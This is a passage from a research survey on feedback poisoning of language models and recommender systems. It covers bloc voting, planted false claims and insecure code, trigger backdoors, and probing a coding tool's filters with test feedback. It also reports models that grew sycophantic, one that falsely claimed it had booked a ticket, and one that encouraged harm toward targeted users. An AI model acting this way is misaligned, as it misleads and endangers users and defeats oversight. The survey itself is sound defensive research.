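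VCG also doesn't protect a model from people who are willing to pay to change it. It measures value by willingness to pay, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's strong one. A saboteur can also buy a damaged model while reporting truthfully. Suppose a saboteur joins the three groups and would pay 9 for a damaged model that is worth nothing to anyone else. The damaged model wins by 9 to 8, and the saboteur pays 8.

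## Feedback poisoning by ordinary users of a shared model

Some providers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ordinary users and retrain shared models on them, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. This makes feedback campaigns possible, in which several people or accounts coordinate their votes to change the model. The number of false votes a campaign needs depends largely on whether other people are giving feedback on the same subject. Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

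### How a bloc can replace a shared feature

A simplified example shows how a bloc of accounts could change the shared features of a reward-feature model.

Suppose the developer can use only one shared feature. Responses differ on two criteria, technical detail (A) and enthusiasm (B), which vary independently and by the same amount. Each of 100 honest raters has a weight of 1 or −1 on A and 0.5 or −0.5 on B, and the two weights are uncorrelated. The developer chooses the feature that approximates everyone's weights with the smallest total squared error. A feature that measures only A misses the weights on B, which gives an error of 100 × 0.5² = 25. A feature that measures only B gives an error of 100 × 1² = 100. Any blend of the two gives an error in between, so the developer chooses A.

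If m accounts join and report a weight of 1 on B and 0 on A, A still captures 100 but B captures 25 + m, so B replaces A once m exceeds 75. If each account instead reports a weight of 3 on B, it adds 3² = 9, so nine accounts are enough.

Afterwards, no user can express a preference about A. Suppose one response is a point higher on technical detail and another is a point higher on enthusiasm. A user who gives technical detail a weight of 1 and enthusiasm a weight of 0.5 prefers the first, but the system returns the second because it can only use the weight on enthusiasm. The user could get the first response by pretending to dislike enthusiasm, but that wouldn't make the system select for technical detail.

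With room for two features, the model would keep both A and B. The extra room protects popular criteria better than unpopular ones. If the bloc promotes a third criterion, C, that nobody else cares about, C only has to outweigh B, which has a weight of 25, so 26 accounts with a weight of 1 each are enough. Removing A would take more than 100 accounts, because both B and C would have to outweigh A.

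Capping each weight at 1 rules out the attack with nine accounts, so the bloc needs 76 again. A fixed budget like LoRe's works less well. If the sizes of each person's weights must add up to 1, an honest rater puts two-thirds on A and one-third on B, while the bloc puts everything on B. A then captures 44.4 from the honest raters and B captures 11.1, so the bloc needs only 34 accounts.

Real reward-feature models use the Bradley–Terry formula instead of squared error, which limits what a user can gain by exaggerating. A user who already chooses the more enthusiastic response every time can't exaggerate further but can answer more questions, so the developer also has to limit how many comparisons each account contributes. Even then, the answers alone may not reveal a bloc, because 76 people who sincerely cared only about enthusiasm would produce the same data.

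In this example, the bloc has to grow with the number of honest raters because they also have opinions about A and B. With a million honest raters, it would need more than 750,000 false accounts. A much smaller group may succeed on a subject that nobody else votes on.

### Planting claims with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested how much a single ordinary user could change a model by writing prompts and voting on its responses. Because the model writes every response, a user who wants to plant a false claim first has to get the model to state it. The researchers prompted the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one. The choice was random because an upvote would teach the model very little if it always gave the false statement. In one test, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time. At that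 rate, a user needs about 230 requests to collect 100 upvotes.

The researchers simulated such feedback and used it mainly to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They also ran checks on Qwen 2.5, another model with 7 billion parameters. Each main experiment used 200 poisoned training examples and 1,800 from UltraFeedback. Most experiments used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely while keeping the model close to its earlier version. The table shows how often the trained model chose or produced what the attacker wanted.

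| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. This rose to 51% with the basic attack and to 65% when the attacker also put the target question in the prompt. Each question offered only two answers, so choosing at random would give about 50%. The basic attack therefore took the model from rarely choosing the false claim to choosing it about as often as chance.

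The insecure code didn't check that a program was connected to the right server, which could let someone intercept or alter the data. In all these experiments, scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a provider relying on standard benchmarks could miss the attack.

When Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in the financial news test, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that this is because the poisoned votes all favor the same change, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and hardly counteracts them. Financial news was an easier target than invented animals because the model chose the false news 34% of the time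 before any poisoning.

### Where the attack was weak

People rarely ask an assistant to choose between two prepared answers, so the open-ended results are more realistic. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model kept giving its original answers about invented animals and financial news. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model included the false claims in only 16% of its answers. A single user is very unlikely to supply half of a large provider's feedback.

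The attack seems to be difficult because what the model learns from the attacker's unusual prompts doesn't carry over well to ordinary questions. When the researchers put 200 false answers to ordinary questions directly into the training data, which a user can't do, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. This kind of training can therefore teach the model false facts, but prompts and votes are an inefficient way to do it.

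Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. The model could already write code without the check, so the votes only had to make an existing behavior more common. The researchers suggest that this is easier than overriding what a model has learned to introduce a new concept. If so, campaigns may be more effective at changing behaviors such as tone or readiness to refuse than at changing factual knowledge. Providers usually want feedback to change those behaviors too.

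The effect was also small under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The 11% reported for DPO is far below the 51% or 65% for KTO, although the paper calls the results comparable. The paper also does not make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model.

Hillel and colleagues didn't test a commercial pipeline, where a provider may have its own safeguards or use votes less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes a less direct use of votes. The developers trained models to predict when users would click thumbs up, but found the predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. For example, users often click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions reward flattery. The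 developers now use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. False votes could still affect the ranking, but their influence is probably weaker than if the developers trained on them directly.

### Number or share of poisoned examples

A larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. It tested backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean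 data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

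A likely reason is that the clean data never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the backdoor. The bloc that promoted enthusiasm, by contrast, had to outweigh the honest raters.

These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which gave them much more control than voting does. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from early training survive later safety training.

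Ordinary RLHF may be harder to poison, because false comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% (more than 2,000) before the backdoor reliably reached the final language model. Smaller amounts were enough when the attack covered a single topic or the model trained for longer. The study used one dataset, so it doesn't show whether a much larger one would also require 5%.

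The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes an attacker who wants to impose a complete policy, not just one behavior. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), this analysis shows that such an attacker may need to add many poisoned comparisons. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough to plant one habit on a neglected subject but not to change a model's general behavior.

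Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a kind of bird and received an obsolete 19th-century name. When Michael later asked about other subjects, about 8% of the answers had a 19th-century style. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised the figure to 72%. The added examples probably helped the model learn that the old names went with Michael, not with birds in general. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in a similar experiment, unrelated clean data weakened it.

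The experiment used written answers instead of votes, but it suggests that a provider could test a suspicious batch of feedback by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the batch with everyone else's data.

### Attacks on coding tools

Researchers had already studied user feedback as a way to attack coding assistants. These tools often record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and how they then edit it. Edits give an attacker more power than votes do, because the attacker writes part of the text that the system learns from. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven parts of a coding tool that can learn from feedback, including the language model, the filters on requests and suggestions, and the store of past answers that the tool reuses.

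Researchers demonstrated two attacks on systems they had built from published designs. The first system added examples from past users' feedback to each new request it sent to GPT-3.5. By submitting feedback that contained hidden instructions, the researchers got the system to suggest code that ran remote commands, led to malicious websites or displayed spam. This resembles planting a false memory, except that it affects other people's answers. It requires no retraining, so the number of clean examples matters only if they keep the system from retrieving the poisoned one.

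The second system kept training on its users' feedback. A small number of crafted examples gave it backdoors that made it produce vulnerable code, advertisements or malicious libraries. The researchers found existing defenses ineffective against these attacks.

An attacker can also use each update to learn what the provider's filters let through. The paper describes submitting several kinds of harmless feedback, waiting for the next version and checking which kinds had an effect. The attacker can then design the real attack to get past the filters. A filter that works against a fixed set of bad examples may therefore fail against someone who keeps adjusting.

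### Defenses with proven limits

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. Most such proofs assume that the attacker corrupts a fixed dataset before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead covers an attacker who watches the model learn and can adjust the attack at every step. Each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the provider limits the values a data point can take. The paper then calculates an upper bound on the long-run average damage.

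For example, suppose a provider keeps a running average of ratings between −1 and 1. Honest ratings average 0, and 5% of all ratings come from an attacker. If the attacker always gives the highest rating, the long-run average moves to 0.05, and no adaptive strategy can move it further. The provider could reduce the effect by pulling the estimate toward zero, but this would weaken the effect of honest ratings by the same proportion. The researchers' method helps the provider choose how much accuracy to give up for protection. They worked out the bounds only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, so the method doesn't yet provide a guarantee for a language model.

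Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, protect DPO against an attacker who reverses up to K of N comparisons. They assume a simple model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this case, reversing a comparison changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses' features are. The provider can therefore calculate how much harm each false answer could do without knowing which answers are false. It removes the K comparisons with the greatest potential harm and trains on the rest. The attacker's remaining effect on the training signal is then at most

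K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest potential harm among the comparisons that remain. Removing honest comparisons adds an error of its own, which the researchers also bound.

In the main experiment, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. When the attacker chose the most harmful comparisons to reverse, the method reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on honest data from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against an attack that pushed the model toward a particular target, where the best version had a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. Against smaller attacks, the method could make the model worse, because the provider discarded useful data.

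The guarantee fails if the provider underestimates K. It also covers only false answers to comparisons already in the dataset. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the user also writes the prompts and can add examples on a subject absent from the honest data.

Some attacks are impractical even against a system with no special defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who alter the rewards a system receives while it learns. For problems where rewards are weighted sums of features, it proves when an attacker can force a chosen behavior with only limited changes to the rewards. Suppose three responses score 0, 0.5 and 1 on the only feature. A positive weight makes the third response best, a negative weight makes the first best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal. No weight makes the middle response the clear winner, so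 an attacker who wanted the system to choose it would have to keep altering rewards for as long as training continued.

Having fewer features therefore limits which behaviors an attacker can single out, but it also makes it easier for a bloc to push out a criterion that honest users care about. A developer can't choose the number of features on security grounds alone.

### Limiting what votes can change

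A provider can also avoid votes where it has a better source of information. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule supplies the rewards, training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. For example, an automatic test could penalize code that skips the server check, however many users upvote it, but developers can't write such a test for humor or tone.

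*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies a model that keeps learning factual claims from a partly poisoned stream, with a language model judging which to accept. Such a judge could reject a claim that contradicts well-known facts, but it would probably have more trouble with false news about recent events.

The provider can also use personalization to limit poisoning, by letting each user's votes change only that user's own weights and learning the shared features from raters it has selected and can identify. However, the features may miss things that matter to users but not to the selected raters, and a dishonest rater could still poison the features.

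## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and feedback without a campaign

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' votes. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Nobody is known to have organized the votes. The case shows that even sincere feedback can help make a shared model worse.

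### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

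OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

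Later reporting puts more of the blame on the votes. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the votes, so it is unclear how much of the change the votes caused.

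OpenAI had some warning, because some expert testers said the model felt slightly off and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users. But the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the A/B tests preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on a model trained to please users, because flattery could improve both the training reward and the test result.

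OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in math, science and coding. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating.

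### How a small bias can move a shared model

A provider that combines reward signals has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose, for illustration, that a user states a mistaken belief, and before training the model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. The primary signal scores the correction 0.1 points higher. But 52% of users prefer the agreeing answer, which gives it a lead of 0.08 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The provider takes a weighted average of the signals and trains with a KL penalty of β = 0.04.

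| Primary signal | Users' votes | Unrelated signal | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 34% |

The votes triple the rate of agreement even though they never outweigh the primary signal. Adding the unrelated signal also makes the model agree more often, even though it scores both answers equally, because it takes weight from the primary signal. Changes that look harmless separately can therefore combine to increase agreement.

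Collecting more votes wouldn't remove the lean toward agreement, because it is a real preference and doesn't average out as random errors do. A campaign would have to add about 42,000 votes to a million evenly split ones to reach the same 52%, while a mild preference shared by many people can produce that result without any organization.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for this effect. In the notation used here, training changes the rate of agreement by

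p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

where p is the rate before training, and M₁, M₀ and M are the averages of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers and all answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The exponential gives the highest rewards extra influence, so a few very highly rated flattering answers can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. A model that almost never agrees with a particular mistake has a p close to zero, and training usually changes it little.

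To see how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers added mistaken beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A provider that looks only at the average over all questions could miss the increase.

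Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may believe the false claim in the prompt. Users who vote in a product rate answers to their own prompts, whereas a provider can have paid raters judge answers to other people's prompts. The researchers also propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with false claims to keep the rate of agreement where it was before training. A provider would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

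### Heart reactions at Meta

OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave to votes, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the weights used in a similar experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would leave a heart on a response, which happens about once in 1,000 responses. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and changing only the weight on hearts.

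| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful. It also learned to end conversations, because people often leave a heart on a friendly goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in every reply. It still got the most hearts in the A/B test, so a provider that judged the versions by hearts alone would have released it.

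Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals because people rarely like being refused. Filtering out the feedback behind this bias helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues kept most of it, including hostile feedback, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Much of this design's protection against false feedback therefore comes from other reward signals, which lose influence as the weight on hearts grows.

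### Sincere votes and campaigns

The GPT-4o update shows that a major provider used ordinary users' votes to train a model that hundreds of millions of people then received. Research on deliberate poisoning had mostly simulated this step. But the update isn't evidence that a feedback campaign has succeeded, because a person who gives a thumbs up to a flattering answer they enjoy is reporting their preference truthfully.

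A strategyproof rule wouldn't have solved this problem, because it lay partly in what the votes measured. Someone may enjoy one compliment without wanting an assistant that praises every idea, but they can't express that difference by voting on a single answer. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

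The incident also can't show how many false votes a campaign would need, since OpenAI hasn't said how many votes it used. It does suggest that a campaign to change a model's tone would be easy to notice. Users complained about the update right away, whereas few people would notice a change confined to an obscure subject.

### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

Several months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warned about training on user feedback. The researchers trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users in four settings. In one, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as drug use. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The other two involved political questions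 and people considering a harmful act for the first time.

Another language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers gave a thumbs up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs down to the worst-rated sixteenth, trained the model on these, and repeated the process. The booking model learned to claim it had bought the ticket, and the therapy model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

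In a further test of the therapist, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved harmfully toward them, while treating everyone else properly. In their online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share, much as with poisoned examples.

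Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the targeted behavior because the test questions lacked the background information that triggered it. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up most of the training set. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking model from lying about its purchases, but it began talking users out of their trips instead. The therapist model still became harmful, apparently because it learned from the remaining, milder conversations that more encouragement earned better ratings.

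The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often it does. The experiments also differ from the GPT-4o update, which changed the default for everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that users could, deliberately or by accident, train in harmful behavior that appears only with their own profile. A user who did this deliberately would be using votes to get around the model's restrictions, and the provider might see nothing wrong in its overall test results.

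### Personal profiles and agreement

In its first statement on the update, OpenAI proposed more personalization as part of the remedy, including a choice of default personalities. Separate settings would keep one person's taste for praise from affecting how the model responds to everyone else. However, giving a model information about a user can make the model more agreeable.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible sources of sycophancy. It counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorsed something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The study's automated grader matched human judgments on about 92% of examples.

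They first examined three sets of human preference data. Many pairs of responses were equally agreeable. Among the rest, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that were true or otherwise deserved it. The researchers conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they didn't train models on the data, and strong optimization can turn a small preference into a large change in behavior. The datasets also sometimes differed sharply. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the site now called Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while people in a dataset designed to capture diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one.

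Another source was the written instructions for AI judges, which many developers now use in place of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with judges that emphasized each value and again with judges that favored its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judges emphasized the values and 36.9% when they favored the opposites. A provider that replaces users' votes with an AI judge can therefore reintroduce some of the same bias through the judge's instructions.

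Personalization had the largest effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages to suit particular fictional users and sent them to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged across the 14 models from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the message, as it also seems to when memories weaken refusals. Long conversations that fit a fictional user's character also raised the rate by about two points, even when they came from a different user.

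The profile's effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Real memories are also often sparser and less relevant than these profiles, so the increase could be smaller in everyday use.

The effect of personalization also depends on the kind of conversation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of users. The descriptions generally made the models more emotionally validating. In debates, the models also became more open to the user's position. But when users asked for personal advice, the models became more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem, so a warmer tone doesn't always mean more deference.

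A user who notices that a model favors them may have reason to misreport in order to get a more honest answer. For example, a writer who wants frank criticism could say that a stranger wrote the essay, just as the parent overrated serious answers to correct the assistant's mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction, which would give the writer less reason to lie.

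## Recommender systems and users who act to shape feeds

Services that recommend videos, songs and products learned from individual users long before language models did, and many users know that these services learn from them. This makes the services useful for studying how often ordinary people change their feedback to influence a system. Some users also coordinate openly because they think the system treats somebody unfairly.

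### Naive and strategic users

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* models a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. The platform first fixes its algorithm. In each round it recommends something, the user clicks or scrolls past, and the platform updates its belief about which of several types the user is. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable at that moment, while a strategic user anticipates what the platform will eventually believe and acts to get the best recommendations in the long run, taking into account the effort of acting against their own taste. Since the strategic user cares about the long run, the platform can't remove the incentive to act strategically by waiting before it uses new data.

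In the paper's main example, a film service recognizes three types of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on both. Suppose, for illustration, that the service has 50 horror films and 50 comedies, and a user would enjoy 40 of the horror films and 25 of the comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, the service classifies them as liking both genres and recommends films from the whole catalog, of which they enjoy 65%. If they ignore every comedy, the service recommends almost only horror, and they enjoy about 80% of the recommended films.

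The service gains too if it earns money from clicks, because the click rate also rises from 65% to 80%. The paper proves that a platform which values engagement never does worse with a strategic user, as long as the user values that same engagement with content they like and dislikes engaging with content they don't. There is no such guarantee when the platform's and user's interests diverge further.

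Other models change who moves first. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user commits to a way of engaging and the platform adapts to it. This fits someone who decides in advance not to click on junk they find hard to resist. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, new users choose what to watch while the platform is still learning their preferences, and their choices end up making their different tastes easy to tell apart. People with minority tastes may have to exaggerate most, as they do when a provider pulls its estimates toward the average user.

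### Why old data can mislead

Strategic behavior makes it harder for a platform to predict the effects of changing its algorithm. In the example, the service has recorded no clicks on comedies from the user. Suppose a new rule against violent content removes 35 of the horror films this user likes. Only 5 of the remaining 15 horror films appeal to them, so the service predicts a click rate of 33%. But the user would now do better to click only on comedies, and the click rate would settle at about 50%.

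A platform can overestimate its loss from a change to its algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* also constructs cases in which a platform predicts a loss from a change that would benefit it. Even a tiny change can make the prediction badly wrong, because it can shift a strategic user from one pattern of behavior to another. Naive users don't cause this problem because their clicks depend only on what they see, so a platform with a detailed enough set of user types can reuse their data to predict the effects of a change.

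However, a more detailed set of types can backfire when users are strategic. Suppose the service adds a fourth type that closely matches the behavior a user has been faking, but recommends films the user dislikes to people of that type. The user then has to distort their clicks even more. Tracking something that seems harder to fake, such as viewing time, works only until users find out that it is tracked.

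The paper argues that strategyproofness is too weak a goal. A service that recommends only videos everyone hates is strategyproof, since no pattern of clicks would improve the recommendations. The paper calls an algorithm trustworthy if users have no reason to strategize and honest behavior gives them at least a minimum benefit. It recommends offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. Someone who wants serious videos at work and light ones in the evening could then switch between two feeds instead of keeping two accounts.

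### How many people do this

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no new information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behavior couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

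Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most to the algorithm rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time did. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to rate 3.6 more songs on average and to skip more songs within the first five seconds, apparently giving up some enjoyment of the music to give the algorithm more information. Older participants adapted as well as younger ones.

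These results show that people adjust their feedback to what they believe about an algorithm, but rating more songs honestly isn't misreporting. The researchers couldn't count false ratings because they didn't know anyone's true tastes. They also found no clear sign that the information about the algorithm had more effect on people who expected recommendations, although those people had more to gain from using it. Some participants may have taken the information as an instruction, but that can't explain why people who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, since the researchers had never mentioned those controls.

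The survey after the experiment gives better evidence of misreporting. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use elsewhere or hide things from them. About 47% described clear strategic behavior, 28% didn't, and the rest were ambiguous. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up to hear more punk. Others didn't like songs they enjoyed because they worried about getting too many similar ones. The 47% is rough, since the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

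*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports a survey of 100 people, of whom 68 had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it in their own feed and 62 had avoided something to get less of it. Thirty-two had tried to change what other people saw. Most of those who boosted content wanted to promote sources they liked or supported, while those who avoided interacting with content often wanted to limit harmful or political material.

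Both studies recruited people through online research panels, whose members may know more about algorithms than most people. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a consultancy's much higher figure, that 94% of regular social media users have acted to manage their feeds. But that figure covers any kind of action, including honest ones such as blocking an account they dislike.

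### Helping a minority's favorites survive

Many recommenders infer one person's taste partly from other people's, so one user's clicks can change another's feed. Some TikTok users have organized campaigns to engage with creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models such a campaign using a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform can't learn the whole table, so it keeps the strongest patterns and drops those below a threshold. A small group with unusual tastes produces a weak pattern, so the platform drops it and shows the group popular items they don't want.

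Suppose there are 100 popular items, each with 100 fans who rate it 5 and have no interest in anything else. One niche item has only nine such fans. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √(100 × 5²) = 50 for a popular item and √(9 × 5²) = 15 for the niche one. A platform with a threshold of 20 drops the niche pattern. If one fan of each popular item gives the niche item a false rating of 2, the strength of the weakest pattern rises to about 25, so the platform keeps it and the nine fans get their favorite. The 100 helpers still get their own favorites, which they rated higher.

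The campaign fails if all 100 helpers are fans of the same popular item. The pattern that separates the popular item's fans from the niche item's nine fans then has a strength of only about 14, so the platform drops it and recommends the popular item to those nine.

The paper proves that a campaign succeeds if the false rating η is lower than every majority user's rating of their own favorite and

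α² < min(σ², η²m + R) − η · √n · A

Here α is the threshold, σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, m is the number of helpers and R is the sum of the squared honest ratings of the niche item. There are n popular items, and A is the highest total rating the helpers give to any one of them. In the example, the left side is 400 and the right side is 625 − 2 × 10 × 5 = 525. If all the helpers share one favorite, A rises from 5 to 500 and the condition fails.

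The helpers get the same recommendations as before, so they have a reason to join only if they care at least a little about the niche fans. The model also leaves out the time they spend rating things they don't like. A platform that wants accurate recommendations gains because nine more users are satisfied and nobody is worse off, and one that wants engagement gains from the helpers' extra activity. The second gain is less convincing because it depends on insincere clicks being worth as much as sincere ones.

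The researchers tested a simpler campaign on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of about 85,000 users to pick two books for each reader from four options. They then altered the data to simulate 80% of the readers of popular books adding a book by one of ten little-known authors and showing interest in some of those authors' earlier work. For readers who really had chosen these authors' books, the original model recommended those books 7% to 58% of the time, depending on the author. After the campaign, the figure was at least 90% for every author.

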